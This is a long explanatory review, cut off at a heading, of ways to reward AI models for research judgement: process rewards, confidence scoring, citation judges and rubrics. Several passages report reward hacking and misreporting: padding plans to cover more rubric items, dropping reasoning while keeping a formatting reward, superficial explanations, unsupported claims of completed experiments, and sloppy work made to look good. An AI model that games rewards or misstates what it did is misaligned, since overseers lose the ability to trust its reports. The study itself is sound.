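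Most of this reward is for following a sound procedure. In the flu task, an agent that completes all ten steps and then submits a wrong conclusion still earns 10/11 of the maximum. The steps also work partly as a checklist. In a successful attempt that Xu and colleagues published, the agent checked the model's errors for patterns and found a correlation of 0.961 between one week's error and the next, which is a reason to distrust the model's very small p-value. The agent earned credit for running the check and went on to the next one without revising the model. It would have earned nothing for a sensible check that is missing from the graph.

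Ten experts from the relevant fields reviewed the types of evidence, the order of the steps, the required checks and the rules for accepting a step. They did not review the models' attempts, so their approval doesn't show how often the program accepts bad work or rejects good work.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in two stages. It first imitated 5,620 verified analyses, then practised with reinforcement learning. They compared different rewards on DataSciBench, a separate set of data-science tasks:

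| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4% |
| Imitation | 46.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a reward for the final answer | 49.5% |
| Imitation, then DiscoPO with a reward for each step | 56.3% |

Rewarding each step added 6.8 percentage points over rewarding the final answer. This is good evidence that process rewards help with long analyses, although imitation contributed about twice as much.

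### Rewarding honest confidence

Research findings are rarely certain, so a reward for correct findings should also depend on the agent's confidence. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported conclusion. The reward can instead use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the agent does best, on average, by stating its true confidence. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

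Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from the reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
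| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model earns the most by stating a confidence of 0.6. In general, if its chance of being right is p, stating p earns p² on average, so it also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In the invented medical dataset, an agent that claimed a discovery with 90% confidence would earn −0.81, and one that reported no relationship with the same confidence would earn 0.99.

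Some proper scoring rules don't work in this formula. The logarithmic rule, for example, adds the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could instead earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

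Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 0.37 with the ordinary correctness reward and 0.03 with theirs, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with theirs. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same formula. Damani and colleagues tested question answering, not experiments, but the reward would work in any environment where a program can check the conclusion.

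### Does the designer have to know the answer?

One objection is that a program can check a conclusion only if someone already knows the answer. Training may therefore teach a model to rediscover known results rather than make new discoveries.

The simplest version of this worry is that the model will remember the answer. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) raises this concern about AI systems in science, and its chemistry tasks hide which variables matter and how they interact. CausaLab draws new equations for every attempt, so there is no fixed answer to remember.

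Unexpected findings are harder to reward. If an agent notices a mistake in one of SciDisco's reference analyses and reaches a better conclusion, it loses the credit for its submission. Even a correct reference may not be the only reasonable answer. *CONFIRM* (2026), on AI analysis of brain scans, notes that independent analysis methods often lead to different conclusions from the same data. A simulated world avoids this ambiguity, but it is simpler than the real one. SciGym's experiments, for example, have no measurement noise.

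Supporters of rewarding correct findings usually argue that a good method remains useful when the answer is unknown. Students, for instance, learn to experiment in teaching laboratories where the instructor knows the result to expect. Duan and colleagues expect the ability to recover hidden systems in SciGym to carry over to working out mechanisms from real experimental data.

The training studies partly support this reply. SciDisco raised Qwen3-14B's score from 20.0 to 35.2 on DiscoveryBench, which asks for hypotheses about scientific datasets. Xu and colleagues found no files shared between the benchmark and their training data. The improvement was smaller on a test of business data analysis, from 12.4% to 17.8%, and a specialised model with 8 billion parameters scored 38.9% on the same test.

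Lorup's results are less encouraging. Training on replication studies did not make the model better at comparing two laboratory measurement methods; its success rate went from 14% to 13%. Its score on a broader test of laboratory analysis rose from 0.50 to 0.61, but mainly because it finished more of the questions. Its accuracy didn't change on questions that it answered both before and after training. The model had learned to complete its work more reliably, which is useful, but its scientific reasoning had not improved.

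Designers can also create tasks with known answers from datasets whose true relationships they don't know. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled the columns, so that the right answer was that there is no relationship, and also added artificial outcomes with a signal of known strength. They used these methods only for testing, but a training environment could mix such versions with ordinary tasks. For computer experiments, a designer could check a new finding by repeating the experiment with fresh data. This would expose many lucky results, though an error in the experiment's design would affect the repeat as well.

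These methods can reward some findings that nobody knew beforehand, but they don't reward the choice of question. In SciDisco, a correct answer to a trivial question earns the same reward as a correct answer to an important one.

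## The case for learning judgement from past research

Scientists constantly judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. They build on some papers and ignore others, and during a project they keep some ideas and drop the rest. Supporters of a third approach regard these choices as judgements already recorded in past research. They train a model to predict these judgements and use its predictions to reward new proposals, so nobody has to run an experiment during training.

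Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, argue that past papers can guide training where execution rewards are impractical. Most science can't be done in a software sandbox, and in medicine, carrying out a half-trained model's flawed plans would waste resources and raise ethical problems. They compare their method to an apprenticeship, in which an adviser criticises a plan before anyone carries it out. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, appeal to David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

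Most of these methods use a reward model, which supplies the reward by predicting how good an output is. They differ mainly in which verdict the reward is based on.

### Citations

Tong and colleagues treat citations as the scientific community's judgement of a paper and call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They first train a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. They then use Scientific Judge to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for the ideas it proposes.

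Tong and colleagues formed about 700,000 training pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. More than four-fifths of the pairs are in physics. Both papers in a pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, so neither has a large advantage from its field or age. The more-cited paper must have at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap must be at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count.

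One of their test cases pairs *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, about an algorithm for reinforcement learning, with *Self-Foveate*, about a way to generate training data. The papers appeared a week apart in July 2025. To see how such a pair would work in training, suppose the first has 40 citations and the second has 10. The gap is 30 citations, or 75% of the higher count, so the pair qualifies and the first paper is the right answer. Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates, then writes eight answers. If six choose the first paper, the calculation is:

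| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Second paper | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

A lead of 4,000 citations to 10 would have produced exactly the same rewards.

Citation counts partly reflect how popular a topic is. If more people were working on reinforcement learning than on generating data, the reinforcement learning paper had more potential readers to cite it, however good the other paper was. Matching by subfield can't fully remove this advantage, so the model can earn reward by learning which topics are popular. The reward doesn't depend on whether either paper's method works. When a trained version of Scientific Judge correctly chose the reinforcement learning paper, its reasoning covered topic, wider research trends and "citation momentum". It also predicted that optimization algorithms would stay relevant longer than methods for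 producing data.

Similarly, a famous group may attract more citations for the same idea. Scientific Judge doesn't see the authors' names, but an abstract can reveal the group by naming its models. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) describes a citation predictor that models the effects of author, venue and topic, and uses a training method meant to keep it from relying too heavily on patterns from prestigious settings. Tong and colleagues built a test set of 541 pairs in which both papers have a link to the same computer scientist, but they did not match the training pairs this way.

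Citations may also become less useful as a record of human judgement. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that language models from different companies tend to favour the same papers when choosing what to cite. The researchers did not detect this shared preference in experts choosing from the same papers. The experiment covered only one topic, but if the pattern is general and researchers let models choose their references, a reward based on future citations would partly teach models to favour the kinds of papers that earlier models tended to cite.

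### How well the citation judge predicts

Tong and colleagues showed each test pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The results for two of their larger models were:

| Test | Qwen3-30B, before | Qwen3-30B, after | Qwen2.5-32B, before | Qwen2.5-32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fields and period as training | 66.3% | 80.6% | 62.2% | 83.7% |
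| Papers from 2025 | 71.6% | 78.2% | 62.3% | 74.1% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 59.4% | 65.8% | 55.9% | 76.9% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 70.5% | 63.9% | 61.5% | 78.7% |
| Peer-review scores | 76.8% | 87.7% | 58.4% | 84.8% |

The best untrained model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7% on the first test. Some of the largest gains, however, reflect models learning not to choose papers by their position in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 7.0% to 72.1%, but its initial score was so far below chance that it must have been choosing mostly by position.

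The test on later papers matters because a model may remember which older papers became famous. In a further check, Tong and colleagues used papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-30B still improved from 69.6% to 81.4%. They took the citation counts in July 2026, when these papers were less than a year old, so the check measures early attention, and work that the field recognises late would count as a failure.

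The peer-review test used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It shows that the judge learned something reviewers also value, but the comparisons were easier than choosing between two good projects. Tong and colleagues drew the papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and the median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

### From judging papers to proposing ideas

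In the second stage, the policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals for each paper. Scientific Judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each proposal's reward is its win rate:

reward = comparisons won ÷ 7

A proposal that wins six of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.86. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always 0.5, even if all eight proposals are poor.

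Tong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025. For evaluation, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which of two proposals would receive more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version on 81.5% of papers from the same period and 83.0% of later ones.

Most of this improvement did not depend on learning from citations. When an ordinary Qwen3-4B that had never trained on citation pairs supplied the rewards, the policy won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the same period and 70.5% on later papers. Citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 points, respectively. The rest of the improvement came from training the policy to earn rewards from a language model, and other language models judged the results.

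Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposed studies. Their results show that the trained model writes abstracts that other models predict will be cited. This is weaker evidence than that of Lu and colleagues, who implemented their model's ideas.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that comparing abstracts of papers with different goals encourages a model to notice popular topics and impressive phrasing. They had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted papers into five levels, from 0 for almost no citations to 4 for at least 40 a year. Their reward model predicts the level from the goal and the idea:

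reward = 5 × predicted level ÷ 4

A four-year-old paper with 80 citations averages 20 citations a year, which puts it at level 3. A new idea with the same predicted level would receive 3.75.

The reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, chose the exact level 48.0% of the time and was within one level 90.6% of the time. A prompted GPT-5 chose the exact level 27.7% of the time. Kale and colleagues then trained an idea generator on a separate half of the papers and compared its ideas with published ideas for the same goals. The share of its ideas judged impactful by majority vote was 30.7% before training, 26.6% after imitating published ideas and 51.7% after reinforcement learning. Imitation may have failed to help because the generator learned to copy neglected papers as closely as influential ones.

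This design should reduce bias towards fashionable goals, because GRPO compares several ideas for the same goal and the goal's popularity gives none of them an advantage. A fashionable method can still raise an idea's predicted level, however, and these ideas were also not tested.

### Which idea performed better

Experimental results show more directly whether an idea works. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on shared language-processing benchmarks. A language model described each idea without its results, and the model being trained had to predict which idea in each pair scored higher on a particular benchmark.

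The researchers compared two ways to train Qwen3-8B. In supervised training, the model learned to give the correct answer for each pair directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its reasoning before answering and received a reward of +3 for a correct prediction or −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to 1 point for formatting. Some versions first learned to imitate a small number of written explanations. The table gives accuracy under Tong and colleagues' both-orders rule. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

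| Model and training | Language leaderboards | Other domains | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Supervised on answers | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DAPO) | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Explanations, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

Supervised training worked best on familiar benchmarks, where a prompted GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Reinforcement learning did slightly better in other domains, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Its largest lead there was 3.4 points, or about 24 of 705 pairs. Every trained model scored more than 20 points lower outside the domain of its training data.

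The reasoning was also less informative than one would expect from the scores. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stopped writing reasoning but still collected the formatting reward. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The version that scored best in other domains shortened its explanations to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Most of the trained models did favour newer ideas on the easiest pairs, perhaps because newer ideas are often better.

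A leaderboard is still a biased sample of research. It includes few ideas that failed too badly to be published, and a method's score can reflect careful tuning as well as a good idea. The researchers suggest using such a predictor to shortlist ideas or reward AI agents, but they did not test whether it leads to better research. A research world model would go further and predict an experiment's result without running it.

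### What researchers did next

A published paper mostly leaves out the decisions that led to it. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) recover some of these decisions from commits, the dated records of changes to a project's code. Among about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they found 599 with a suitable commit history. A language model grouped the commits into 13,271 decisions, such as trying a new component or adding an experiment, and checked each decision against the code.

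Gong and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these sequences. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for proposing next decisions similar to the researchers' own. A language model scores each proposal, giving up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project, such as the baselines, and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action, such as adding or replacing something. The scoring ignores finer details, so raising the batch size to 16 counts as the same decision as raising it to 32. On projects held out of training, the average score was 1.20 out of 4 after imitation and 1.51 after reinforcement learning.

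In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the histories contain lessons that papers leave out. They prompted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with written advice based on 19 projects. Advice drawn from the sequences of decisions raised the model's average score from 1.33 to 1.62, while advice drawn only from the final papers had almost no effect.

The reward measures how closely the model's decisions match the researchers', not whether they show good judgement. Researchers later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of the recorded decisions, but the model gets the same reward for reproducing those as for reproducing the ones they kept. A decision better than the human one could get no reward. The model is also given only the task description and the earlier decisions, without the experimental results that presumably prompted the next step. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026)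 also uses human work as the standard, measuring how much guidance a prompted model needs to arrive at the ideas of later papers.

### The preferences of one researcher

Researchers disagree about which ideas are good, so a reward based on the whole community may suit none of them. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) trains a separate reward model and idea generator for each of five "researchers". Three are language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), and two are human PhD researchers. Each rated 2,000 ideas that AI systems had generated for 400 real research requests.

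A reward model based on Qwen3.8-27B learned to predict one researcher's ratings. Gu and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to propose ideas, with this reward:

reward = predicted preference − quality penalties − format and length penalties

Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. A separate model rates the idea from 0 to 4 on each of faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each point below 4 lowers the reward by 0.25. If an idea has a predicted preference of 4.6 and loses four quality points in total, its reward is 3.6.

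The penalties guard against over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. They mattered more than the personal preferences. Terra preferred ideas from the full method in 69 of 76 comparisons when Gu and colleagues removed the quality ratings from Terra's version, and in 51 of 76 when they removed the preference reward instead.

The researchers also compared their generators' ideas with GPT-4.1's. The language models preferred the generators' ideas in 57% to 68% of comparisons. One PhD researcher preferred them in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would favour the generators at least this often about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively, so the human evidence is weak.

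The reward models provide clearer evidence about human and AI taste. The model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings ordered that researcher's pairs correctly 80% of the time. On the same pairs, a model trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings was correct 75% of the time, but one trained on Haiku's ratings was correct only 46% of the time. The models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review, which may explain part of the difference. The result is still a reason for caution about Scientific Thinker, because only language models evaluated its ideas.

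### Rubrics from published papers

Goel and colleagues use papers to work out what a good research plan should contain. A language model reads a paper and writes research goals, each with a rubric that lists the requirements for a plan to achieve it. A second model selects the best goal from each paper and the ten best requirements from its rubric. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at major conferences.

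During training, the policy is given only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan using the rubric. A requirement counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, which include giving specific details and having no overlooked flaws. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten requirements scores 0.7. This works without a stronger grader because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan. Early in development, the policy exploited the rubric by writing longer and longer plans, which covered more requirements, so Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plan but not of the reasoning before it.

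In 225 hours of evaluation, machine-learning experts preferred the trained Qwen3-30B's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubric requirements. Grading by panels of language models also showed relative improvements of 12% to 22% across machine learning, medicine and recent preprints from other fields. Training in one field often helped in others, which suggests that the model learned some general habits of planning.

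The human evaluation makes this stronger evidence than the citation studies, but it measures how plans look to experts before anyone tries them. A rubric can also favour the approach its source paper took. For example, one research goal is to design a system that improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric requires learning by trial and error and a stopping rule that compares successive versions of the instructions, so a sound plan that solved the problem another way would lose points.

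Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and scientific value to the people who set the goals, so their reward doesn't cover the choice of question either.

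## The case that research judgement resists scoring

Sceptics doubt that anyone can score the choice of a research question in a way that training could use. They argue that a project's value takes years to appear, that luck and execution obscure it, that training mainly improves work that is easy to check, and that a model will exploit any quicker measure of value. Some of them still expect AI systems to take over most research.

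### Slow feedback

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the AI researcher Chris Olah argues that research taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. At three a year, a researcher sees 30 outcomes in ten years. The two training runs by Si and colleagues each produced about 300 times as many:

| Source of feedback | Calculation | Outcomes |
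|---|---|---|
| A researcher's projects over ten years | 3 × 10 years | 30 |
| Training run on the mathematics task | 256 ideas × 40 updates | 10,240 |
| Training run on the language-modelling task | 128 ideas × 68 updates | 8,704 |

The training runs could be this large because each idea was a change to existing code that a computer could test quickly. If a developer instead trained on whole projects that took two years each, running 256 at once, 40 updates would take 80 years, because GRPO uses the results from one group to update the policy before it proposes the next. More computing power would not shorten the wait if each project still took two years.

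The developer could use finished projects instead, but they pose the same difficulty as citations. A model may have learned from its training data how old projects turned out, and it is too early to judge recent ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, suggest testing models on research completed after their training data ends. This keeps the outcomes out of the training data, but it is still too early to judge the research.

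One reply is that people acquire judgement even though they see so few outcomes. They also learn from smaller decisions, such as which odd result to investigate, where feedback comes much sooner. They can predict a mentor's advice before asking for it, then work out why if the mentor disagrees, or guess a paper's results before reading them. Olah recommends having a mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. He also suggests that researchers watch what happens when other people try ideas they have had themselves, because a researcher who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue. This feedback is less reliable than the feedback from completing a project, but there is far more of it.

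A model could learn in similar ways. It could practise predicting a mentor's advice, for example, which resembles how Gong and colleagues trained on researchers' recorded decisions. It is less clear that skill at small decisions would carry over to choosing projects. In people, both draw on the same knowledge of a field, so improving at one often helps with the other. But judgement about projects develops more slowly and often transfers poorly between fields.

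Another reply is that models' research judgement may be improving even when it doesn't seem to be. People usually ask whether a model's idea is good enough to use, and the answer can remain no for years while the ideas get better. This happened with a coding task in which twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment where two AI debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the models had been improving since GPT-3.5 when measured against a list of 14 requirements. Small errors caused some of the later failures, such as a missing minus sign that made the debaters cooperate.

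In 2023 the task would have looked impossible to score automatically, because the attempts were too poor for a check to tell them apart. Research judgement may look unscorable for the same reason, but a project's value would still take years to appear. The 14 requirements describe an experiment that had already worked, and nobody can write such a list for a project that hasn't started.

### Luck and execution

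A project's outcome, even when known, is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. Suppose well-chosen projects succeed 40% of the time and badly chosen ones 20%. A researcher who sees 15 of each has about a 15% chance of seeing the badly chosen projects succeed at least as often. With 5,120 of each, as in a training run of 10,240 rollouts, the expected gap of 1,024 successes would be more than 20 times the typical chance variation. Luck is therefore a serious problem only when there are few outcomes, as there are for whole projects.

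Averaging over more rollouts doesn't correct for poor execution if it mostly affects one kind of idea. Suppose an ambitious idea would reach an accuracy of 0.62, but the code-writing model can implement it 42% of the time. A minor change reaches 0.50 and runs 84% of the time. If failed code scores 0, the ambitious idea scores 0.26 on average and the minor change scores 0.42. More rollouts would strengthen the policy's preference for the minor change. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their code-writing model failed to implement many promising ideas. A better model would reduce this problem, at least for experiments that consist of code.

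It can also be unclear which decision in a rollout deserves the credit. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* points out that research agents may work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes, and that training then reduces everything they did to one number. This problem led to an influential prediction that reinforcement learning would struggle as tasks got longer, because the reward would arrive further from the actions that earned it.

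*Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who has worked with Anthropic, uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a counterexample. Developers trained this model with a simple rule-based reward, and its responses grew from a few hundred tokens to ten thousand while its accuracy in mathematics rose. The essay explains this by proposing that a model learns to evaluate its own partial attempts, so the external reward only has to keep that evaluation roughly accurate.

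Process rewards can also assign credit more precisely. *AREX* (2026) describes an agent that searches for answers to difficult questions and earns a bonus for steps annotated as decisive. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches situations that recur across attempts at the same task, so what happened in one attempt can inform the credit in another. These methods need either many attempts at one task or a reliable way to identify the decisive steps, and a two-year project usually offers neither.

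### Work that is easy to verify

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what a research paper implies is "fuzzy", because reasonable experts may disagree. People can still give useful feedback on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Training is hardest on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think many research tasks are like this, since whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones.

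In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes a growing gap between the two kinds of work. He estimated that in March 2026, AI agents could succeed about half the time on software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years, if the tasks were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas. This was about 20 times the length of task they could manage in a more varied set from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He had expected a ratio of about four.

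Greenblatt thought that the same models had quite bad judgement in many areas, and that their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He gave agents an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, and they made as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how much effort each deserved. These are one person's impressions of models from early 2026, but he had used them on a wide range of projects.

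His explanation only partly supports the sceptics. A good test helps during training, when the developer can use it as a reward, and again when the agent is working, when it can use the test to find and fix its own mistakes. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. In his view, agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only the developer can readily check, and the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If he is right, a good score for research judgement would help less than supporters of scored environments hope, because the trained model would still have no test to rely on for a new problem.

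*Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* argues that the lack of a verifiable reward can't be the main reason judgement lags, because people learn literary taste and scientific judgement from noisy, incomplete feedback. Its alternative explanation is that training improves the decisions a learner is responsible for. A child who is handed a science project learns only to carry it out. She would find out which questions are worth asking by choosing her own. Most research environments hand the model a project. The essay doesn't report an experiment on research taste, but a developer could test the idea by letting one model choose its questions and giving the same questions to another.

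Research that is hard to score varies in how hard it is to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between tasks with a number to increase, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, though it is harder than reading a score. The main check on conceptual work is people thinking about it, which is a much weaker check. The sceptics' argument therefore applies more strongly to choosing a theory or a research programme than to choosing the next experiment.

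### Diversity in place of taste

Perhaps an AI system doesn't need good taste to do good research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Anthropic's Jan Leike says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on supervising AI systems focused on such tasks. But he also says decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time. If models remain poor at these decisions, he suggests, they could try many things that a person with better taste would reject, then filter the findings.

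Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that if taste means only the ability to choose directions that produce good results, it is debatable whether researchers need taste or just diversity. An idea's elegance may be a poor guide to whether it works. Their example is training a model on labels that are sometimes wrong. Estimating the probability that each label is correct may sound very elegant, yet work less well than simple self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

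How far diversity can replace taste depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. If 2% of an agent's ideas work, it needs 35 independent attempts for an even chance of a success. If better taste raises the proportion to 10%, it needs only seven. When each test takes two hours, the agent with worse taste needs 70 hours of computing instead of 14, which a developer can easily afford, but with two-year projects it needs 70 years of work instead of 14. Greenblatt similarly compensates for agents' poor judgement by having them do more low-value work, but he thinks they would need taste at least as good as the best human experts' to use expensive resources more efficiently than those experts do.

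The attempts also have to differ from one another. Wen and colleagues ran nine AI agents in parallel and found that they made faster progress when each started from a different research direction. Agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few approaches. The researchers supplied the different directions, so the diversity came partly from human judgement. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse. The ideas were concentrated in a few directions, and many that sounded principled didn't work. This supports the doubt that anyone can tell in advance which ideas will work, but the agents still had to recognise early signs of failure and change course, which also takes research judgement.

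Someone must also be able to recognise a success, which Wen and colleagues did with an automatic score. Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times, but repetition can't show whether a reliable result is important.

### Exploiting a quicker measure

Since the true value of a project takes so long to appear, a developer might reward something quicker to obtain, such as an expert's rating or a prediction of future citations. Sceptics expect models to learn to score well on these measures without doing equally valuable research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes research look correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. According to Gu and colleagues, a policy may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or unsupported claims to have completed experiments.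 In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt reports that when large tasks are hard for a program to check, models often make sloppy or incomplete work look good.

An imperfect measure can still be useful. Suppose a score is the sum of an idea's true quality and a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring idea out of 256 will score about 4 points above average, with roughly half of that coming from error and half from true quality. Random error makes the chosen idea look better than it is, but choosing by score is still better than picking at random. The greater danger is that a policy learns to produce errors in its favour. If claiming to have completed an experiment always adds a point, training will reinforce the claim whether or not it is true.

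Scoring research by approval may also penalise the most original work. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

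*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) accepts that most science depends on judgements with no answer key, but argues that models can learn to make them from institutional records. A developer can also occasionally check a quick measure against real outcomes, as Lin and colleagues do by running some of the proposals that their prediction model rates highly. This works well when an experiment takes hours, but for whole projects the feedback is slow again.

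### Questions that divide the four views

The disagreement between the four views depends largely on questions that experiments can help to answer:

- Does rewarding measured results improve a model's best ideas, or does it mainly teach the model to make safe proposals? Supporters of measured rewards expect the best ideas to improve if the training tasks are varied enough.
- Can a model predict the results of experiments well enough to replace most of them, even for proposals unlike those it has seen? If it can, training needs far fewer real experiments.
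- Can designers prevent cheating, and does cheating that they miss affect a model's behaviour elsewhere? Supporters of rewarding correct findings think that a metric alone invites it, while sceptics expect models to exploit any quick measure.
- Do scores for research judgement agree with experts and with how research turns out? Learning from past research depends on this.
- Does skill learned on short, scored tasks carry over to problems that nobody knows how to score, including those in alignment research? Supporters of measured results and correct findings generally expect at least some transfer, and sceptics expect little.

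## Does rewarding results produce better ideas or only safer ones?

Si and colleagues built two environments and used each one to search for ideas with prompted models and to train a model. The search found methods far better than the baseline code. Training raised the average score of the model's proposals but did not improve the best ones.

### The executor and its two tasks

Si and colleagues' automated executor implements and runs the ideas. Its implementer has a code-writing model draft ten versions of the changes in parallel and keeps the first that fits the supplied code. A scheduler then assigns the experiment to a worker to run. Each idea for the language-modelling task needs eight graphics processors, so a group of 128 ideas occupied 1,024.

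That task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss (prediction error on validation text) of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Si and colleagues instead gave every idea 25 minutes of training and used 1 ÷ loss as the reward. They timed only the best idea under the contest's rules.

The model could propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture, so the researchers guarded against cheating by protecting how results were measured. On the mathematics task, the validation code is in a separate file that the executor can't read or change. On the language-modelling task, the researchers froze the evaluation settings and added the one-token-at-a-time test for leaks of future tokens.

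### What the search found

| | Mathematics: accuracy | Language modelling: minutes to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline code | 48.0% | 35.9 |
| Best idea from search | 69.4% | 19.7 |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 |

The human result in mathematics is the best from a Stanford course that gave students the same problem and time limit. The other human result is the speedrun record as of December 2025, which shows how much room for improvement remained.

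Claude-4.5-Sonnet found the winning mathematics method in the second round of search. The method dropped two of GRPO's safeguards, the reweighting and clipping of updates, and then tuned the settings. The best language-modelling idea came from Claude-4.5-Opus, which combined changes to the architecture with tuning and with averaging the model's weights over the course of training. Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, but Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early. Still, both environments clearly contained good ideas, and the executor could run at least some of them.

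### What training changed

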